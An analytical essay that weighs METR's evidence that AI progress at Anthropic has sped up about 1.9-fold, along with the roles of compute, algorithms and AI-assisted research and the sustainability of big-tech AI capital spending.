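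METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with some models left out. The results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. Almost all were around 2, according to *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that covers AI risk. The acceleration therefore nearly disappears under some of these choices, but not under most.

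When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. One is that Anthropic's earlier progress looks too slow, which Bot Mutiny describes as understated scores and 80,000 Hours describes as Anthropic catching up with its rivals. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do, which would make comparisons with competitors' models misleading.

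A developer that is catching up can seem to accelerate even if the frontier is moving no faster. Suppose the frontier gains 14 points a year, and a developer that starts 6 points behind draws level within a year. It gains 20 points, or 1.4 times the usual number. To gain 1.9 times the usual number, it would have to start almost 13 points behind, which is eleven months of progress. Anthropic was probably not that far behind in late 2025, since its Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon that November than GPT-5 had in August, so catching up could explain part of the 1.9 but hardly all of it. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but 80,000 Hours reports that he ended up convinced.

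METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, about when the public ECI began to rise faster, so it leaves out most of the industry's slow year after GPT-4. That makes the baseline less of a concern, though METR concedes that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If METR is right, the speedup since October 2025 is a second acceleration, in addition to the one in 2024.

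A more serious limit is that AECI consists of tasks with easily checked answers. METR cautioned that the speed-up might not extend to "messy" tasks, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Ramez Naam's sceptical case, described earlier, uses data on real work, but it concerns OpenAI and Google, so it doesn't test the Anthropic result directly. The index can also understate progress. METR found that growth in AI's mathematics scores had not sped up much, according to 80,000 Hours, even though AI systems were solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades.

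### Steady growth in compute and faster growth

METR concluded that the speed-up at Anthropic was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". Chan and Huamani make a broader claim, writing that METR ruled out the growth of computing power as the reason. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, and progress would have been slower without that growth. But compute that grows at a steady rate can't explain why the yearly gain increased.

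Some other input must then have changed a great deal. By Ho and colleagues' central estimates, if compute still contributes 0.25 units a year, algorithms have to contribute 0.80 instead of 0.30, or 2.7 times as much, to make the total 1.9 times as high. Ajeya Cotra similarly estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling overall progress through better software alone requires algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report.

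Anthropic's public accounts are consistent with METR's conclusion. Even if compute were the only input, making the slope of progress 1.9 times steeper would require spending growth to rise from threefold a year, the 2025 rate, to about eightfold. Spending actually grew 3.8-fold in the year to the first half of 2026. Total spending is only a rough guide to training compute, but these figures show no sign of a change as large as the one required.

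METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely for much the same reason. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's report, explains that because returns diminish and progress depends on scaling compute, a large acceleration would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast. METR thinks that input is AI, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that guess and the 1.9 estimate are right, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

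The 80% is a guess with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. It also describes the situation in October 2026, not the start of the speed-up. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic was likewise fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, though it considered its models a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. 80,000 Hours mentions hiring, new data and a research breakthrough as possible initial causes.

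### Compute for experiments and for running Claude

Training is only part of what Anthropic's researchers use compute for. They also run experiments that never become part of a released model, and they run Claude to write code and test ideas. If either of these uses grew faster after October 2025, spending could have contributed to the acceleration even if training compute kept growing at the same rate.

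Cotra's simple model gives a way to estimate the effect. It weights research labor and experiment compute equally, so the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of their product. Tripling that speed requires a ninefold increase in the product. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labor has to increase ninefold. If Anthropic has twice as much experiment compute as it would have had on that trend, a 4.5-fold increase in labor is enough.

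Anthropic's accounts suggest that its experiment compute got a much smaller boost than that. If training, research and internal use had kept their 2025 share of its compute spending, they would have received about $4.6 billion in the first half of 2026 instead of $5.9 billion, so the shift gave them nearly 30% more. In Cotra's model, 30% more experiment compute makes algorithms improve about 14% faster. Some of the extra money must have gone to training and internal use. This is a crude check, because the accounts don't separate the three uses, but it gives little reason to think that extra experiment compute was the main cause.

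The compute used to run Claude is harder to assess. METR had data on Anthropic's spending on AI agents. Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, says that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary customers, but this is more a figure of speech than an estimate. Claude needs chips to assist researchers, so AI assistance and spending are not fully separate causes. What METR attributes to AI comes from both better models and more chips to run them, in unknown proportions.

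METR also found no evidence that limits on training compute, experiment compute, data or algorithmic progress would prevent further gains at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding. Because the finding is about future shortages, it doesn't show how much additional experiment compute helped over the past year.

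### How much does AI speed up the researchers?

Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress initially required a four- to ninefold increase in effective research labor. She thinks it may now take around a tenfold increase, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Tenfold here means every researcher working ten times faster, which would help more than a team ten times as large.

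The estimate is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls in October, staff put their gain from the best internal model at about 12-fold on average. That was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. The agreement adds little support for the estimate, because METR considers the polls very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

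METR had criticized this kind of evidence before it began the assessment. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected to a staff survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also cited its own research on how badly people judge such gains.

Measuring code output avoids relying on staff opinions but has other problems. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024 to conclude that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. His argument assumes that each line is as useful and concise as before, and others at METR disagreed with it. Twofold is his minimum, so his result is compatible with the four- to ninefold increase that Cotra's model requires, but also with a much smaller one.

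### A single jump at Mythos

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks training compute may matter more than METR's finding suggests. As 80,000 Hours reports his argument, Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for a jump, he finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. (This happens to match METR's figure for all developers, but he reached it differently.)

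Anthropic's figures partly support his argument. When the company released Claude Opus 4.7, it reported that its best models had been gaining about 13.6 AECI points a year and that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic would have gained nearly 26 points in a year, about 12 more than before. Mythos Preview's 5.8-point jump would account for almost half of that extra gain. Without it, the rate would be about 1.5 times the old one. Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, was only 1 point above the line, although better research methods should have helped it too.

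Ord's argument could hold even if METR is right about compute. A developer's compute could grow fivefold every year while it trains a much larger model only every second year. Its scores would jump with each larger model, and a line fitted to a short period that includes a jump would overstate the rate of progress, even though compute had never grown faster.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the benchmark scores are not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic did not redact. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Outsiders can check Ord's argument but not that evidence. Ord's figure lies within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so he and METR agree that progress accelerated but disagree about how much.

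### Models missing from the public index

METR's data include three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that their training finished in July, August–September and September–October 2026. Anthropic gave an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card (technical report) for its Claude Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newest unreleased models. These models therefore raise the estimate only modestly. They matter mainly because they show that scores kept rising quickly after Mythos, which is why Zvi rejects the idea that there was a single jump and no other change.

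Epoch AI's public index, which excludes models that outsiders can't test, showed no second bend by November 2026. The missing models don't fully explain the difference, because a constant delay before release would only postpone the bend. If Anthropic always took four months to release a model, a speed-up in October 2025 would appear in public scores from February 2026, leaving nine months of faster progress by November. At 1.9 times the usual 14 points a year, scores would then be about 9 points above the old line, well outside the range around Epoch AI's trend. Instead, Anthropic's best public model was near the line, tied for first place.

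Both records could be accurate if Anthropic started from behind, if the delay before release grew, or if the internal benchmarks in AECI rose faster than the public ones. An industry-wide 1.4-fold acceleration would put the November scores only about 4 points above the line, which is within the expected range, so the public index can't rule it out. But the index makes a near-doubling of the pace across the whole industry unlikely.

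### Anthropic's own figures and its safety threshold

Anthropic has its own reason to measure acceleration because its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety rules for developing more capable models, includes a threshold for AI progress at twice the rate otherwise expected. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold requires one year to bring as much progress as two years at the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The policy therefore depends on the same distinction as METR's compute finding.

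The published estimates rose during the autumn.

| Source | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private version of that report | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | at least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | about 1.7 |
| METR, November, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, November, all developers | 1.4 |

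The first two rows don't strictly contradict each other, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader of the public report could not have known the figure was so close to 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not.

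Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded the day METR published. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details would help competitors go faster. He also promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. Anthropic still described that analysis as forthcoming when it issued the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

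Outside Anthropic, reactions to the report varied. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year and now says he was seriously wrong. Zvi changed his views only slightly and was surprised that others were surprised. On November 6, Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold.

Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current models. METR saw forecasts for future models during its assessment, but Anthropic redacted them.

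## What would have happened without the spending, and what effects are still to come?

AI would probably have improved much more slowly since 2023 without the growth in compute that the spending paid for, even though the spending explains little of the acceleration. Much of the spending has not yet contributed to a released model. But the supply of new chips is growing no faster than before, so there is little reason to expect progress to speed up when they come into use.

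### If compute had grown more slowly

A world without the spending is hard to define. The four companies spent $821 billion on capex from 2023 to 2025, close to the roughly $807 billion they would have spent if capex had grown 30% a year from its 2022 level. The changes after 2023 were in how much of the money went to AI chips and how quickly frontier developers could use them. It is therefore more useful to ask what would have happened if those developers' compute had grown more slowly.

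In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. If compute had grown twofold a year instead of fourfold, the horizon would have doubled half as often between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and reached 33 minutes instead of 320. By this estimate, the best model of late 2025 would have been weaker than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

Whitfill and colleagues used the same model to forecast progress from OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which keep to the historical pace until about 2028 and then slow down. They converted the dollars to FLOP and applied the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth. An AI model that succeeds at month-long tasks 50% of the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that succeeds 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend implies.

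A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones, because more of the growth toward distant milestones happens after it begins. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months until 2028 and every 14 months after that. A milestone two doublings beyond the 2028 level would come 14 months late, and one six doublings beyond would come 42 months late. The delays are longer if extra compute brings diminishing returns. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

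The strongest objection to the model is that compute is its only research input. When the appendix adds human researchers, halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that version assumes research staff grows 1.6-fold a year and leaves out AI systems that do research. With the appendix's other values, if compute grew fourfold a year and AI assistance multiplied effective research labor ninefold every year, halving compute growth would lower horizon growth by only about 28%. Nobody has shown that labor can grow that fast for long, but METR's findings at Anthropic make it hard to justify leaving AI labor out.

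Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) goes further and argues there is a good chance that AI systems could keep speeding up software progress without additional hardware, though it is a rough research note with tentative conclusions. Kwa and colleagues took a position in between, expecting limits on compute to slow the growth of horizons "somewhat", partly offset by more investment in algorithms.

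Compute and horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, but so did other inputs, including research staff, so the trends alone can't show which input mattered. Most record-setting models up to late 2025 also used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. If horizons depended on compute, they must therefore have done so mainly through experiments, which outsiders know very little about.

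The forecast's dates already look too late. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings from the 12-hour horizon METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. At one doubling every 131 days, models would reach a one-month horizon around June 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. This is only a rough check, because it extrapolates well past the longest tasks METR can test. Still, a slowdown in 2028 can delay only the milestones that models haven't reached by then.

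### Better methods that need more compute

Slower compute growth would hold back AI progress more if algorithmic improvements only help in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence that this is true of many improvements. They started from a 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that language models needed 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance, and tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

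In one study, researchers trained small models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten, and the combined reduction was smaller than the product of the separate ones.

Next they compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM (long short-term memory network) that it replaced, training both at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach an easy accuracy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to a typical 2023 training budget, they estimated a 352-fold advantage for an early transformer. A second change also helped more at larger scale. In 2022, researchers corrected earlier advice on how to divide compute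 between a bigger model and more training data, which cut the compute needed by another factor of 3.7.

Gundlach and colleagues can account for a total gain of 3,360-fold at 2023 compute budgets. Those two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a developer with only 10^16 FLOP, about a millionth as much compute, the total gain might be just 20-fold.

If this is right, bigger budgets produced much of what other studies count as algorithmic progress. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, but developers could get most of its benefit only by training much larger models. Without growing budgets, the old trend would have lost some of its algorithmic gains as well as its gains from compute. But a benefit that grows with the logarithm of compute still follows a straight line when compute grows at a constant percentage rate. The result is therefore evidence that spending sustained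 the trend, but not that it steepened the trend.

The main weakness is the extrapolation. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slopes becomes a large one over a millionfold increase in compute. The two changes still made up most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25%. But they say researchers have had much less practice finding the best settings for large LSTMs than for transformers, so the true gap could be smaller. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, so it doesn't show whether the methods behind the 2024 acceleration depend on scale in the same way.

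### Capacity that has yet to produce a model

Models typically come out ten months after companies record the chips they use, so models released in November 2026 could use chips recorded by January. The four companies spent roughly $470 billion from February to September, more than a third of their total since the start of 2023. Little of that would normally have contributed to a released model yet. The table lists some of this capacity and other capacity still to come. It estimates when models using that capacity could be released by adding ten months to the date chips were recorded, or seven months to the date a site opens.

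| Capacity | Opening or delivery | First models at the typical lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chips recorded in the third quarter of 2026 | Delivered | May–July 2027 |
| Last two buildings at Stargate's Abilene site | November 2026 | June 2027 |
| 1 gigawatt of Amazon's chips for Anthropic | By the end of 2026 | By July 2027 |
| Rented capacity that reached Microsoft late | January–June 2027 | August 2027–January 2028 |
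| OpenAI's growth from 1.9 to perhaps 12 gigawatts | By the end of 2027 | By July 2028 |
| Meta's Texas site | Lease begins in 2028 | August 2028–July 2029 |
| Meta's Louisiana site | Lease begins in 2029 | August 2029–July 2030 |

These are targets, and several rows overlap, since the Abilene buildings are part of OpenAI's total. Epoch AI reports the target for Amazon's chips and OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027, which is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. The figure of 12 is only an illustration of that forecast. Fitzgerald gives the dates of Meta's leases, the later of which agrees with Epoch AI's September 2025 estimate that the Hyperion site in Louisiana would be ready in late 2029 or 2030. Not all of this capacity will train frontier models. Microsoft, for example, rents GPUs partly to serve its own cloud customers.

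### What a delayed effect would look like

Delayed spending can steepen the trend only if the compute now on its way into service is growing faster than the compute before it, and so far it isn't. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, called Rubin. The pattern is similar for the largest single data center. According to Epoch AI, the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year.

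Chips sold by autumn 2026 will typically contribute to released models by summer 2027. Until then, spending can raise the rate of AI progress only if frontier developers take a larger share of the chips or put more of their own compute into training and experiments.

If the spending had a delayed effect, some developers' research compute would start growing faster first. Six to 18 months later, their models would start gaining more points a year. That faster pace would continue, whereas a single larger training run would raise scores only once. If scores rose faster with no earlier change in compute growth, AI-assisted research would be a better explanation. Assuming the longest lag for chips, 18 months, purchases up to September 2026 should have had their effect by March 2028. If scores aren't rising faster by then, delay would no longer be a good explanation for the lack of a visible effect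 from those purchases, though it could still explain the lack of one from Meta's new sites.

A small effect would take years to show in record scores. If the ECI's yearly gain rose from 14 points to 16, a record score would take about three years to exceed the predicted range, whose upper limit in November 2026 was about 6 points above the trend line. Fitting a line to many models' scores would reveal the change sooner, if nothing else changed the trend.

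OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, which will make delayed effects of the spending harder to measure. Suppose a pause delays the next record by two months, leaving scores 2.3 points below the trend, and the developer catches up over the following six months. Scores then rise at almost 19 points a year during the recovery, a third faster than the normal 14, even though the long-run trend hasn't changed. This temporary increase is more than twice as large as a lasting rise from 14 to 16 points a year. Chips also keep arriving during a pause, so the first large training run afterward may use more compute than it would have otherwise. Tests for a delayed effect should therefore compare dates well before the pauses with dates well after them.

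### When the developers run out of other people's chips

Frontier developers have increased their compute faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it, and that share can't exceed 100%. The top five held 38% at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will reach 80% in mid-2028. If the world total grows only 2.5-fold a year, as new chip sales are, they will reach 80% around August 2027.

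From then on, their compute could not grow much faster than the world's. If progress depended only on compute, slowing from fourfold to 2.5-fold growth would cut the ECI's yearly gain by about a third, from 14 points to roughly 9. Epoch AI calculates that to keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capex every year, even with chips getting cheaper. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth, because AI capex is already approaching 1% of the world's yearly output.

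If spending stopped growing, progress would slow over several years rather than stop suddenly, and the slowdown might at first look like ordinary variation between models. In an invented example, the industry has 15 units of compute, 10 of them bought in the past year, and keeps its budget constant while chips improve by 30% a year. If no old chips wear out, it adds 13 units in the first year, 17 in the second and 22 in the third, so its stock grows 1.9-fold, then 1.6-fold, then 1.5-fold.

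Longer training runs, another source of growth, may reach their limit at about the same time. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects runs to reach nine months by around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029), after which making them longer would be hard to justify. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so developers would need more chips or better use of them to keep up that pace.

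Earlier warnings of a slowdown have not yet come true. In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that investors would expand in steps, waiting to see the returns from each cluster before paying for one ten times larger. It expected a trillion-dollar cluster around 2035 instead of 2030, because bigger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI assumed in this forecast that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year. By November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold.

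### Customers compete for the same chips

Even if total compute keeps growing, developers may have to use more of it to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how much text the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran one large open model, Kimi K2.6. The researchers calculated how long a rack of chips would take to read a request and write a reply, then adjusted the result to match 111 real tests. The estimate ranges from 500 million to 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a second and is lowest for long requests. Epoch expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year.

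Demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year, judging by the number of tokens that Google and the industry as a whole process. Researchers estimate that programmers alone could use 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. Even if capacity started at five times demand, tenfold annual growth in demand would close the gap in about 18 months. The comparison is rough because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens being processed come from small, cheap models. Some of the demand also came from lower prices and would disappear if prices rose.

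Signs of compute rationing had appeared by spring 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic's subscribers began reaching their usage limits faster at peak hours and that the company blocked some outside tools from its flat-rate plans. OpenAI began shutting down its video service, Sora, while its coding assistant reached four million users a week.

The estimate of capacity counts every chip as available for customers, so it doesn't show how much would remain for training. If a developer's compute quadruples in a year while the share it uses for customers rises from half to three-quarters, its research compute only doubles, and a trend that depends on research compute becomes half as steep. A developer can instead shift spending away from serving customers, as Anthropic did in early 2026.

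More efficient models could ease the pressure. Meta told investors in October that it expected to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, according to Fitzgerald. Customers' payments also fund the next round of chips, so a developer that turned away too many customers would eventually have less to spend on training.

### Can the spending continue?

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have begun to spend more on capex than their operations bring in. Their free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capex, was negative in the third quarter of 2026, while Microsoft's was positive. The four companies together still had $62 billion in free cash flow over the preceding 12 months, but Fitzgerald calculates that this was 70% less than a year earlier. Epoch AI had predicted the timing in June, when it projected that the combined capex of the four and Oracle would overtake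 their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

Alphabet's position has changed the most abruptly. Its free cash flow turned negative for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, at minus $5.9 billion, then fell to minus $9.1 billion the next quarter, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Chip inventory and a European fine added to the third-quarter shortfall. To help pay for its plans, Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares during the quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

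Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments equal almost two years of revenue at the current rate. They make an abrupt stop in spending less likely, since a company can't easily get out of contracts of that size. They also leave Alphabet more exposed if demand is weaker than expected, although its cloud customers have signed contracts worth $561 billion.

Alphabet says its capex will increase significantly in 2027. One investor told CNA that $300 billion could scare investors. If Alphabet spent that much and its operating cash flow grew by 25%, as its revenue did over the past year, it would need about $90 billion from other sources. It raised $41 billion in the third quarter, so a gap of that size looks manageable as long as lenders and shareholders remain willing to fund it. Amazon also expects to spend "meaningfully more", and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that the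 company could fund its plan.

The AI developers' own finances may not be the first obstacle either. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the largest developers are planning infrastructure that costs far more than their profits and perhaps more than they can raise themselves. But its test case, Anthropic's buildout, suggests that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Epoch published this in August, before Alphabet reported a second quarter of negative cash flow.

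The companies could keep setting spending records even as their spending grows more slowly. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. That would be 35% to 39% more than their guidance for 2026, about half the growth rate of the past year. If chips keep improving by 30% a year and take the same share of the budget, the computing power the companies buy would grow about 1.8-fold in 2027. For it to match the current 2.5-fold growth in chip sales, capex would have to reach about $1.4 trillion. Chips bought in 2027 will typically contribute to models released between November 2027 and October 2028, so AI progress could slow soon after a year of trillion-dollar spending.
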